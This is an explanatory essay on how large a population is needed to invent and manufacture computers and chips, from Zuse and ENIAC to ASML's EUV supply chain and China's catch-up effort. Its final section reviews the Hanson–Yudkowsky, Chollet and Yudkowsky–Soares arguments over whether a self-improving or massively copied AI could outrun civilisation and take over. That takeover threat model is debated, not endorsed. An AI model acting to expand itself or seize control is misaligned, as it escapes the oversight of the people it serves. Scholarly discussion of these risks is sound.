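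The number of people who design a machine can also understate the size of the organisation needed to make it worth building. Colossus was useful because thousands of other people intercepted enemy messages, punched them onto tape and worked on the results. Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre that used it, employed about 9,000 people by early 1945.

### Why not earlier?

Telephone engineers had reliable relays well before Zuse needed them. In Paris in 1920, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo demonstrated an electromechanical calculator that took its instructions from a typewriter. He had already described how to build more general automatic machines. So a lack of components probably does not explain all of the delay between 1920 and 1941.

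New knowledge partly explains why computers were built in the 1930s and 1940s and not in Babbage's time. During the 1930s, several people worked out how to represent logic with switches, and Alan Turing described mathematically what a general-purpose computing machine could do. But Zuse worked largely on his own and designed the Z1 without much of this theory. Demand changed more abruptly. Aircraft designers, gunners and codebreakers had far more calculations than people could do by hand, and their governments cared more about speed than price. ENIAC was first meant to produce mathematical tables, as Babbage's engine had been. The British government lost patience with Babbage's engine, which cost £17,470, but the US Army kept paying as ENIAC's cost rose to about three times the original estimate of $150,000.

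More money alone would not have been enough to get Babbage's engine built. Swade points out that Babbage inherited about £100,000 in 1827 and could have paid for it himself. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with the failure as technology. Weak demand also seems to have mattered, since the Swedish engine worked and was cheaper but found only two buyers.

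### Computers in small countries

Several small countries built computers soon after the war. National teams usually had to build their own machines because hardly any were for sale.

The computer CSIRAC ran its first test program in Sydney in 1949, when Australia had about 8 million people. Trevor Pearcey and Maston Beard designed it at a government laboratory that had developed radar during the war. Australian factories already made radio tubes, and the design was largely the team's own. But Pearcey was an Englishman who had worked on radar in Britain before he emigrated. The machine stored numbers as pulses of sound travelling through tubes of mercury, a technique that engineers abroad had developed for radar. The project's most important imports were therefore Pearcey himself and wartime research.

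Sweden, with about 7 million people, sent several young engineers and mathematicians to American computer projects in the late 1940s. It first built a relay computer, BARK, from about 8,000 standard telephone relays, which were easy to get because Sweden had a major telephone manufacturer, Ericsson. BARK's electronic successor, BESK, began operating in 1953 and was briefly among the fastest computers in the world. Its designers adapted plans from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where John von Neumann's group had circulated detailed reports on its own machine.

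Israel, the most extreme case, had fewer than 2 million people when the Weizmann Institute completed WEIZAC in 1955. The design again came from Princeton, and so did the chief engineer, Gerald Estrin, who had worked on the original. Israel had no industry that could make the vacuum tubes, so they came from abroad. Estrin trained local engineers and technicians, most of whom had never worked on a computer.

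These machines are strong evidence against any minimum *national* population for producing early computers. They are much weaker evidence about the minimum connected population, because each country had access to foreign science, and Israel also had access to foreign factories. They also show that the threshold for producing a computer can be far below the threshold for inventing one. WEIZAC's builders started from plans that Americans had already tested, so they avoided most of the dead ends that make invention take so much work. They also never had to maintain the industries that supplied the machine's parts. If the foreign supply of tubes had stopped, WEIZAC would have run only until its spares ran out.

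### Soviet and East German chips

The Soviet Union's record in microchips suggests that a large population and many engineers are not enough. The country had about 280 million people in the mid-1980s and trained more engineers than the United States did. Sergei Lebedev's small team had a stored-program computer running by 1951 in Kyiv, a city that the war had badly damaged, and Soviet designers went on to produce several respectable machines of their own. But Soviet industry then fell years behind in microchips, especially in making them cheaply and in large numbers.

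The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), blames much of the Soviet lag on a decision to copy American chips. Soviet officials told engineers to reproduce them exactly, and spies supplied samples and equipment. But engineers could learn little from a finished chip about the temperatures, chemicals and routines used to make it. By the time they had worked these out, American and Japanese firms had moved on to the next design. Miller also stresses that the Soviet industry depended on military orders. It had no large consumer market to pay for the long production runs that help factories waste fewer chips.

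The economist Joseph Berliner described a wider problem in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets. Introducing a new product interrupted production and put those bonuses at risk, while success brought little extra reward. These incentives were especially damaging in chipmaking, which needs hundreds of suppliers to keep improving the purity of their materials and the accuracy of their equipment. A supplier that meets its target with impure chemicals can ruin the output of every factory further along the supply chain.

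East Germany had about 17 million people and a strong tradition in optics and precision engineering, and it spent billions of marks on microelectronics during the 1980s. In September 1988, Zeiss presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of its first one-megabit memory chip. Japanese firms had been mass-producing such chips for about two years. In October 1989, the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that East German microelectronics cost several times as much to produce as the international norm and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

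Kristie Macrakis, in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), argues that agents of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, obtained a great deal of Western technology, but that stolen designs kept the country following others and secrecy stopped its scientists from sharing what they knew. Dolores Augustine, in *Red Prometheus* (2007), shows how political control harmed engineers. Werner Hartmann, who had founded the country's microelectronics research centre in Dresden, lost his post in 1974 after the Stasi investigated him.

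These explanations support the claim that organisation matters separately from the number of people. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of organisation, because Western governments also jointly restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc. American firms could buy Japanese materials, use cheap assembly plants in Asia and sell all over the world, while Soviet and East German firms had to develop substitutes for much of what they could not import. South Korea, with about 40 million people, was not under the embargo. Samsung began making 64-kilobit memory chips there in 1983 with a design licensed from the American firm Micron, and became a leading producer within a decade. But Korean companies were also organised very differently from East German ones, so Samsung's success does not show whether access or organisation mattered more.

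Both communist countries fell behind, but they still made microprocessors and memory chips, which factories and armies used. Poor organisation and isolation made these chips late, expensive and scarce, but did not stop either country from making them.

### One connected world

Zuse, Flowers and the ENIAC team invented their machines within about four years of one another. They could not simply have copied each other, because the war kept Zuse apart from the others and Colossus was a secret. When several people invent similar things independently, it is probably because conditions had become right, and any one of the inventors was probably replaceable.

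But these three teams were not independent tests of what a society needs to build a computer. Until 1939, German, British and American engineers read many of the same journals, and their telephone and radio industries had developed together for decades. Between Clement's departure in 1833 and the demonstration of the Z3 in 1941, the world's population roughly doubled. Incomes in industrial countries also rose several-fold, engineers agreed on standard parts, scientists learned how electricity works, and governments began to fight wars that required large-scale calculation. No country went through only one of these changes, so the cases can't show how long the computer would have taken if only population had stayed the same.

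The world of 1941 had about 2.3 billion people, which was evidently enough to build the first computers. The number needed was probably much smaller, because most of those people were farmers with no direct connection to the telephone or radio industries. We can't tell from the histories of these machines how much smaller, because no inventor had to manage with the industries of only 10 million or 100 million people.

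## How many people chipmaking depends on today

Zuse's Z3 had at most 2,600 relays. A fingernail-sized piece of silicon can now hold more than 57 billion transistors, according to *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025), a press release from the German optics company ZEISS. No single firm or country makes such a chip from start to finish. Following an AI accelerator from the mine to the finished package gives a first idea of how many people it takes to make one.

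### From quartz to a finished accelerator

A chip starts as a crystal of extremely pure silicon, which manufacturers pull out of a pot of molten silicon. The pot is made of quartz, and impurities in it would contaminate the crystal. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine most of the world's purest quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene halted both companies' operations there in September 2024. Their mines employ only hundreds of people, so a stage of chipmaking can be very hard to replace even if few people work in it.

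Wafer makers saw the crystal into thin discs, called wafers, and polish them. A chip factory then builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, print a pattern with light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

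ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the patterns. Their finest detail depends on the light and the optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how widely the lenses or mirrors gather light, and k₁ depends on the factory's methods. If k₁ is 0.3, a mercury lamp (365 nanometres, NA 0.6) can print features of about 180 nanometres. The best machines that use ordinary lenses (193 nanometres, NA 1.35) can print features of 43 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light (13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) can print features of 12 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines. It buys about 80 per cent of what goes into its products from other firms and has 5,100 suppliers.

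ZEISS supplies the mirrors. The part of its optical system that directs the light has 15,000 components, and ZEISS says more than 1,200 European partners helped develop the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that only two places, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, can build these optical systems, and that their capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. ZEISS broke ground on an extension at Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into the first new offices in July 2026 (ZEISS, 2026). Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* reports that ZEISS spent about ten million working hours on research for the latest generation of EUV optics. That is 50 times the labour that went into the whole of ENIAC.

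TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, produced the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. An accelerator also needs fast memory, usually high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make and which was in short supply in 2026. TSMC joins the processors and stacks of memory chips into a single package. The package contains an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

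The table gives examples of each stage's workforce, mostly from 2024 or 2025.

| Stage | Main firms | Main countries | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purest quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | United States | Hundreds at the mines |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Siltronic: about 4,400 |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo: about 2,000 |
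| EUV machines | ASML, with optics from ZEISS | Netherlands, Germany | ASML: over 44,000 |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | About 90,000 in total |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC: 90,557 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Micron: about 53,000 |
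| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | Amkor: about 28,000 |

The last column does not add up to the number of people involved in making an accelerator, because most of these firms also make products for phones, cars and other uses. TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025. ZEISS has more than 47,400 employees, but many of them make microscopes or spectacle lenses.

### Direct employees and everyone behind them

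*Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that chip companies employed 236,000 people in the United States in 2023 to make chips or the machines that produce them. The job advertisements in the study covered 85 occupations.

The count of 236,000 is too low because it leaves out people at power companies, chemical plants, universities and construction firms, whom chipmakers also depend on. New factories in Arizona and Ohio have reportedly run late because too few electricians and pipefitters had experience with cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

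Karsten and Koslosky also cite a fuller count, which adds 5.7 jobs elsewhere in the US economy for every job in the chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, and the consultancy Oxford Economics used the same ratio in a forecast. They predicted that a $50 billion federal programme would add 280,000 permanent jobs, 42,000 of them in the chip industry, according to I-Connect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States*.

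The fuller count is too high in one respect, because it includes every job that exists only because chip workers spend their wages. Chipmaking needs some of these jobs, such as producing the workers' food, but not others, such as providing their holidays or fitting their new kitchens. Both counts also reflect today's output and competition. For example, three memory companies that each develop a similar product need more researchers than one would.

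Economists estimate the number of supporting jobs from *input-output accounts*, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose that customers want $100 billion of chips, that each dollar of chips requires 30 cents of supplies, and that each dollar of supplies requires 10 cents of chips. If x₁ is the total output of chips and x₂ the output of supplies, both in billions of dollars, then

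x₁ = 100 + 0.1x₂

x₂ = 0.3x₁

The solution is about $103 billion of output from chipmakers and $31 billion from suppliers. If chipmakers employ 3,000 people per billion dollars of output and suppliers employ 5,000, the chips require about 464,000 workers. Real accounts use the same method, but with hundreds of industries. Counting only the chipmakers' staff for the original $100 billion would give 300,000.

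This method is the most systematic available, but it can't find a minimum. It assumes that half the output needs half the workers, however small the industry gets. If chipmakers buy a thousandth of a country's electrical cable, the accounts assign them a thousandth of its cable workers. That might be ten people, too few to run a cable factory. A small, isolated society would need a whole cable factory even if it made very few chips.

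The accounts still give a sense of scale. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that more than two million people worked directly in the chip industry worldwide in 2021. Adding 5.7 further jobs for each gives a total of about 13 million workers. Just under half of Americans have a job, so at that rate 13 million workers would correspond to a population of about 28 million. This figure is crude, since many countries need more workers than the United States does for the same output, and the problem of the cable factory also applies. But it suggests that most of the world's eight billion people contribute little to chipmaking.

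Some of the people who contribute to chipmaking are working on future chips. ASML has more than 16,000 people in research and development and about 10,000 who keep customers' machines running, which leaves about 18,000 for everything else, including building new machines. A society content with today's machines could do without much of the research staff, but would still need people who understood the designs well enough to fix problems.

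### Informal estimates for a whole civilisation

The best-known estimates start from society as a whole and are openly informal. In 2010, Charlie Stross suggested that maintaining the current level of technology takes between 100 million and one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quotes his reasoning. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which together did most of the world's advanced manufacturing. For the lower figure, he guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, then allowed for mining, refining, universities and so on.

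Stross also pointed out that specialists need successors. If a niche needs 500 experts, it has to train about 20 people a year, which implies that each stays for 25 years on average. It also needs teachers, and extra trainees to make up for dropouts. A simple headcount therefore understates the requirement. In the earlier example of 10,000 such specialties in a population of 100 million, 200,000 people would have to be trained each year. If people live to 80, about 1.25 million reach adulthood each year, so about one in six would have to enter these specialties, even though specialists make up only one in twenty of the population.

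The American chip industry already struggles to recruit enough people. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* reports an estimate that the industry will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, more than half of them engineers. Engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of training, according to a government survey that Karsten and Koslosky cite.

Stross argues that a complex society can't simply choose to be simpler. In an extract from his post in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he compares an early nineteenth-century sailing ship, which its crew could maintain with the tools on board, with a modern airliner. He concludes that a self-sufficient colony on Mars would need to start with 100 million people. But he also says much of the added complexity makes products safer, cheaper to run or more luxurious. People could give up some of that and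 still have aircraft, so his 100 million is closer to an estimate of how many people today's standard of living requires than to the minimum needed for flight.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution with a "seat-of-the-pants estimate" that people in a world of one billion, mostly from richer countries, would be about 15 per cent poorer than they are now. On his account, a smaller population would make people poorer but wouldn't stop them from making advanced products. He added that if the population included today's proportion of poor people, maintaining current living standards would take many more than a billion people.

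The economist John Quiggin took up the question again because birth rates are falling. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (John Q, 2025), he points to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the second half of the twentieth century, its members made nearly everything a modern economy needs apart from some raw materials, and their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980. He also made an estimate based on the United States. He took its population as 400 million, then added 100 million people abroad who make its imports and another 100 million who supply them, for a total of 600 million. The US population is nearer 340 million, which would lower his total to about 540 million.

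The OECD comparison is good evidence that fewer than a billion people could sustain the technology of 1980, which included microchips and personal computers. The American calculation is weaker evidence about today's chips because it measures imports by value, and an economy can depend completely on imports it spends little on. EUV machines make up a tiny share of American imports, but no American company could replace them. One of John Q's readers guessed that with enough automation, 500,000 to a million people could support an advanced civilisation, but gave no calculation.

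### How much a person or firm can know

The physicist César Hidalgo offers a way to think about the minimum number of people without starting from today's population. In *Why Information Grows* (2015), he defines a *personbyte* as the most knowledge and practical skill that one person can hold, so a product that requires more needs a team. Coordination costs also limit how much a firm can hold. He calls this limit a *firmbyte*, and a product that exceeds it needs a network of firms.

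This idea is the D/m formula from Benjamin Jones's work on inventors, with m set to one personbyte and a second limit added for firms. It fits ASML, which buys most of its parts from specialists. But nobody has measured a personbyte or how many a chip requires, so the idea explains why chipmaking involves so many firms but doesn't give a number.

Hidalgo and the economist Ricardo Hausmann had proposed an indirect measure in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). They started from what countries export. A country that exports many products probably has many capabilities, and a product that few countries export probably requires rare ones. For each country, they calculated

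average ubiquity = (1 / number of products exported) × (sum, over those products, of the number of countries that export each)

A low value means the country makes things few others can. But a product may be rare only because it depends on a rare natural resource, such as diamonds, so the method also counts how many other things its exporters make. It then repeats the averaging, using each round's results in the next.

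Small places such as Singapore and Switzerland usually rank near the top under this approach. But they trade heavily, and the rankings don't measure what each could make alone. A country that exports chipmaking equipment may import half its parts.

### The cost of self-sufficiency

In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that if every major region built a complete chip supply chain for its own needs, the initial investment would be at least $1 trillion more than under the existing system, and chips would cost 35 to 65 per cent more.

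The SIA was campaigning for government subsidies at the time, and demand for AI chips has grown greatly since. SEMI, another industry association, reports that chipmakers worldwide bought $40.5 billion of equipment in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would spend $1 trillion in about six years. The $1 trillion estimate also covers only technology that already exists. A region that had to rediscover how to make EUV mirrors would need time and experienced people as well as money.

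Spending plans for American chip factories can't replace such an estimate, because those factories would still use Dutch machines, German mirrors and Japanese chemicals. Karsten and Koslosky report that companies had announced more than $640 billion of private investment in American chip projects by January 2026.

The SIA's figures suggest that large, rich regions could duplicate the industry, though at great expense. They don't show how small a region could be before the costs became unaffordable. A country with a tenth of the customers would have to spread the same research costs over a tenth of the sales, so its chip prices would rise by far more than 65 per cent.

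### China's attempt to replace foreign machines

China is the closest thing to a live test. It has about 1.4 billion people, more than Stross's upper limit, the world's largest manufacturing sector, and a government that has spent heavily on chips for more than a decade. Its third national chip fund was set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). China has also had little choice but to try to make its own advanced chipmaking tools, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell it EUV machines, and the United States restricted exports of many other advanced tools from October 2022.

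Chinese firms have made the most progress with machines that deposit and etch materials. Printing the patterns has been harder. In 2023, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced an advanced phone processor for Huawei without EUV, using older ASML machines and exposing some layers several times. Each extra exposure takes time and increases the risk of an error that ruins the chip. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made machine of the older type. That December, Reuters reported that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

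Reuters also reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. The team that built the prototype included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines and from Japanese suppliers. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware still described the two ZEISS sites as the only places able to make the optical systems for ASML's machines.

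China has 1.4 billion people and plenty of engineers, but the people who know how to make EUV mirrors and light sources mostly work for a few foreign companies. China's difficulties therefore support Timothy Lee's view that people with particular skills matter more than the size of the population. The Chinese EUV project also gives some support to the idea that producing a known technology is easier than inventing it. In 1995, ZEISS held a workshop that helped launch European work on EUV optics, and ASML shipped the first EUV machine for high-volume production 23 years later, in 2018. According to Reuters, the Chinese project was about six years old in 2025. If it produces working chips between 2028 and 2030, it will have taken nine to eleven years, though working chips are an easier goal than high-volume production.

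The test can't show whether China could do this alone, because its engineers learned from foreign colleagues, read foreign research and took apart foreign machines. Success would show that one very large country can catch up while keeping some connections to the rest of the world.

### The simplest computer and the best one

All these estimates concern modern technology, and most assume something like today's prices and quantities. A society that wanted only a working computer would need far fewer people. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage. He bought the wafers and chemicals and repaired second-hand laboratory equipment, so he depended on existing industry, as Zuse had depended on telephone companies. But his work shows that the basic steps of chipmaking can be done without a large factory, using pure materials and a few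 precise instruments. A fairly small industrial country could probably make both.

Keeping old machines running may also take fewer people than building new ones. About 95 per cent of the lithography systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, although many have had spare parts and upgrades. A society that lost the ability to build such machines might keep making chips for decades with the ones it had. Rodriguez estimates that surviving equipment and knowledge would make rebuilding industry after a global catastrophe 3 to 90 times faster than building it the first time, though she warns that her work is a rough draft and may be substantially wrong.

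For a small society, research is a bigger obstacle to making leading-edge chips than the number of chips it needs. An isolated country of 80 million people, about 1 per cent of the world, would need about 150,000 wafers a year to match the world's current use of TSMC wafers per person. A current EUV machine can expose 220 wafers an hour, or about 1.9 million a year if it never stops. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, two machines would be enough, or three or four to allow for breakdowns. But to build those machines, the country would still have to know nearly everything that ASML, ZEISS and their suppliers know.

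ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or €59 per person in a population of 80 million. TSMC's $7.9 billion would add about $99 each. A rich country could afford both, but it would also have to pay for research at hundreds of other suppliers. In a population of one million, the same two budgets would cost each person €4,700 and $7,900 a year, and the two companies' current staff would make up more than 13 per cent of the population. Automation or slower research could reduce these numbers, but a million people could hardly support today's most advanced chipmaking with methods similar to current ones.

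They might be able to make the chips of 1971. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres of silicon. Matching the 57 billion transistors that now fit in an area the size of a fingernail would take about 25 million of those chips, covering about 300 square metres, slightly more than a tennis court. The 1971 chips would also run thousands of times more slowly than a modern processor.

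## Arguments over whether the human requirement applies to AI

A million people could hardly make today's best chips, but an AI company can run many copies of one trained model and buy chips from existing manufacturers. Long before today's AI models existed, people were arguing about whether such a company would still depend on the rest of civilisation, and whether that dependence would slow it down.

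### Hanson on tools and small teams

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for a sudden and extremely fast takeoff. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He doesn't find the basic idea absurd, since economies grow partly through tools that improve other tools, but he argues that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have changed the world's growth rate much for long.

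The closest real case Hanson knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Yet the team didn't become especially productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because he thinks tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

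Robin Hanson thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements and an occasional bigger one, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes on his views by the research group AI Impacts. Measured by citations, no academic field advances mainly in large jumps. If AI is similar, one project can't get far ahead of the rest of the world until it produces as many useful improvements as everyone else combined. A firm that does 2 per cent of the world's useful work on AI would have to become 49 times as productive to match the rest, and its rivals would copy some of what it learned in the meantime.

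Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved only the things around the researcher. A better mouse saves time but leaves the brain unchanged, whereas an AI that improves its own program does the next piece of research with a better program. He uses *recursivity* to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He grants that an early AI would stall if left to improve itself, so people would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others. Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite some of its own rules, stalled after making a few useful changes.

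In Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange, Yudkowsky writes the self-improving case as

dy/dt = f(y)

where y is the system's ability and f(y) is how fast a system with that ability improves itself. He expects such a system either to stall or to explode, because only a very particular f would produce growth at a pace people could follow. That makes the middle look narrower than it is. If f(y) is the square root of y, ability grows roughly with the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion, and any power of y between 0 and 1 gives growth of this general kind. Hanson's own reply is that growth has opened up new ways to grow before, so the question is how much AI differs from those earlier cases.

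Engelbart's story is good evidence that a small team with clever tools can fail to take off. It is weaker evidence about a system that does the research itself, because none of his tools could do that. A reader commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* supports both sides, writing that AI may break assumptions that standard economics relies on, but that a burst of faster growth would fit the long history of human growth.

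### Whether one project could keep its lead

Hanson also argued that the best competitor pulls further ahead of the others if a few crucial choices decide success, and less far if competitors copy one another, share standards or buy inputs from one another. One early form of life apparently eliminated every rival, but farming and industry enriched many peoples. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information having become much harder to keep from others.

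Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from the same mechanism but expects a different outcome. China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could easily import knowledge from other countries. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because genes that improved human brains could not cross into another species. Whether one AI project could outrun the rest therefore depends on how easily its improvements spread to the others. Yudkowsky expects a single project to win, mostly because he expects self-improvement to produce gains so quickly that rivals would have no time to copy it. He admits that open-source chess programs, whose makers share their improvements, moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

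People might gain little from either outcome, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Hanson's view is also compatible with a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson had predicted machine intelligence could make the world economy double every month to every year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after one year. Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether one project or a whole economy of AIs would grow that fast. Even if AI progress needs an entire economy, governments could still have very little time to respond.

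### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, makes the case in terms of minds rather than firms. Yudkowsky answered it almost sentence by sentence in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found.)

Chollet argues that intelligence comes from a brain together with a body, an upbringing and a culture. He notes that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He compares improving only the brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

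Yudkowsky agrees that any learner needs some experience, but he disputes that it needs so much that it slows everything down, since a machine might learn in three days what takes a person three decades. Chollet's point explains why an AI needs a civilisation behind it, but today's AI already has one, because companies train AI models on an enormous amount of what civilisation has written.

Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve every open problem. In a 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that intelligence alone seldom explains why some people greatly influenced history. He mentions William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked in routine office jobs. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from the differences among them about a machine that might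 be much larger or faster, just as nobody could have predicted moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzees.

Chollet writes that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI," and he infers that no AI will be able to build an AI greater than itself, any more than a single human can. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky restates the premise as a claim that human brains, with their particular size and design, can build advanced AI only if some number N of them cooperate for long enough with good enough tools. He sees no reason why N should be the same for a mind with a different size, speed and design. People spent many centuries developing the game of Go, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days.

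The Go result refutes any general rule that one system can't surpass what a civilisation has learned. It is weaker evidence about science. The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can learn by playing millions of games against itself without data from the outside world, but it needs such data to discover how a new material behaves. AI research falls in between, because the experiments run on computers but can need a great many of them. AlphaGo Zero also ran on chips it had no part in making.

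Chollet's last argument is that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that when one part of a system improves, other parts start to hold it back. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers to experiment on, progress would be perhaps 50 times faster. If the computers became a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he guesses it would be at most 5 times faster. He gives no data for either number. If the first guess is right, the bottleneck would remove 95 per cent of the thousandfold speed-up, but 20 years of research would still take only about five months.

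Chollet thinks science has advanced at a roughly constant rate, on the grounds that physics advanced about as much in 1900–1950 as in 1950–2000. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human bureaucracy. Barak disagrees with both and thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists build on earlier results. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists by running simulations. He therefore rejects Chollet's conclusion, though he accepts much of Chollet's account of individual intelligence. Barak also thinks that simulating a large, fast population of average humans would speed up discovery, but he expects progress to come mainly from better tools. These views are hard to test against each other because there is no agreed unit for scientific progress.

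### How well people combine

If one AI project has to match the world's contribution, the size of that contribution matters. A crude estimate is nearly 10²⁶ operations a second, the product of seven billion people, the number of connections in a brain, and the number of signals each connection carries per second. Yudkowsky thinks this greatly overstates what humanity applies to any one research problem. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend years learning what others already know, sleep every night, and can share their thoughts only by talking or writing.

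Together, such factors could greatly reduce the human effort that goes into AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a thousand is a scientist, that one scientist in a hundred works on AI, and that each spends a fifth of the week's 168 hours on it. Seven billion people would then supply the equivalent of 14,000 brains working round the clock. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with the human effort, but he doesn't calculate this.

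Some of the other 6,999,986,000 people in that example grow the scientists' food, run the power stations and make the microscopes. Yudkowsky anticipates that Hanson would ask why AIs wouldn't also have to spend most of their effort supporting themselves. He answers that humans need a whole brain for even the dullest job, whereas an AI could earn money from simple tasks with a small part of its computing power. But if many AIs offered the same service, they would drive down the price. His answer works best if one project is already far ahead, and he and Hanson disagree about whether that would happen.

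Yudkowsky's main example of people combining their abilities badly is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's strongest player, played against a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although Yudkowsky thinks the team played much better than its best members could have played alone. Yudkowsky later added a note saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence. His reply to Chollet uses the game again without this caveat.

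He also thinks science gains surprisingly little from extra scientists. His rough impression is that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had risen enormously. Problems may get harder as fast as new scientists arrive, discoveries may have to come in order because each depends on the last, or universities and funding agencies may waste most of the extra effort.

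These explanations have different consequences for AI. If institutions are the cause, AIs that organise their work better could gain far more from large numbers than humans do. In Becker and Murphy's model, for example, easier coordination makes larger teams worthwhile. If problems are getting harder, AIs face the same problems. If discoveries have to come in order, a million copies would help little, but a single, much faster system could help a lot. Yudkowsky favours the institutional explanation, though he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. His argument that AI could outperform civilisation with modest resources depends heavily on that explanation.

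### Copies that use human industry

On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that population growth which takes humans centuries could take AI minutes. A new copy starts work as an "adult", with everything the original learned. They also point out that computers seldom stay barely able to do something for long. For example, speech recognition required the most powerful machines for only a few years. So once an AI exists that could take over if it had a million copies, they expect it to have them soon. They give little weight to comparisons between one copy and one person.

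Copying an AI model avoids the slowest step in building a human workforce, which is training each worker. The society with 10,000 specialties in the earlier example had to train 200,000 specialists a year just to replace those who retired. If a model had learned a thousand of those specialties, every copy would have all of them, and none would be lost when a few copies stopped running. Henrich's explanation for the loss of tools in Tasmania, that too few learners matched their teachers, doesn't apply to exact copies.

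But copies of an AI model have the same gaps in ability as the original. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a recorded conversation, uses the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI could not have sped up AI research indefinitely by running a trillion copies, because GPT-3 could do only a little of the work and people had to do the rest. More copies help without limit only if the model can do every essential part of the job.

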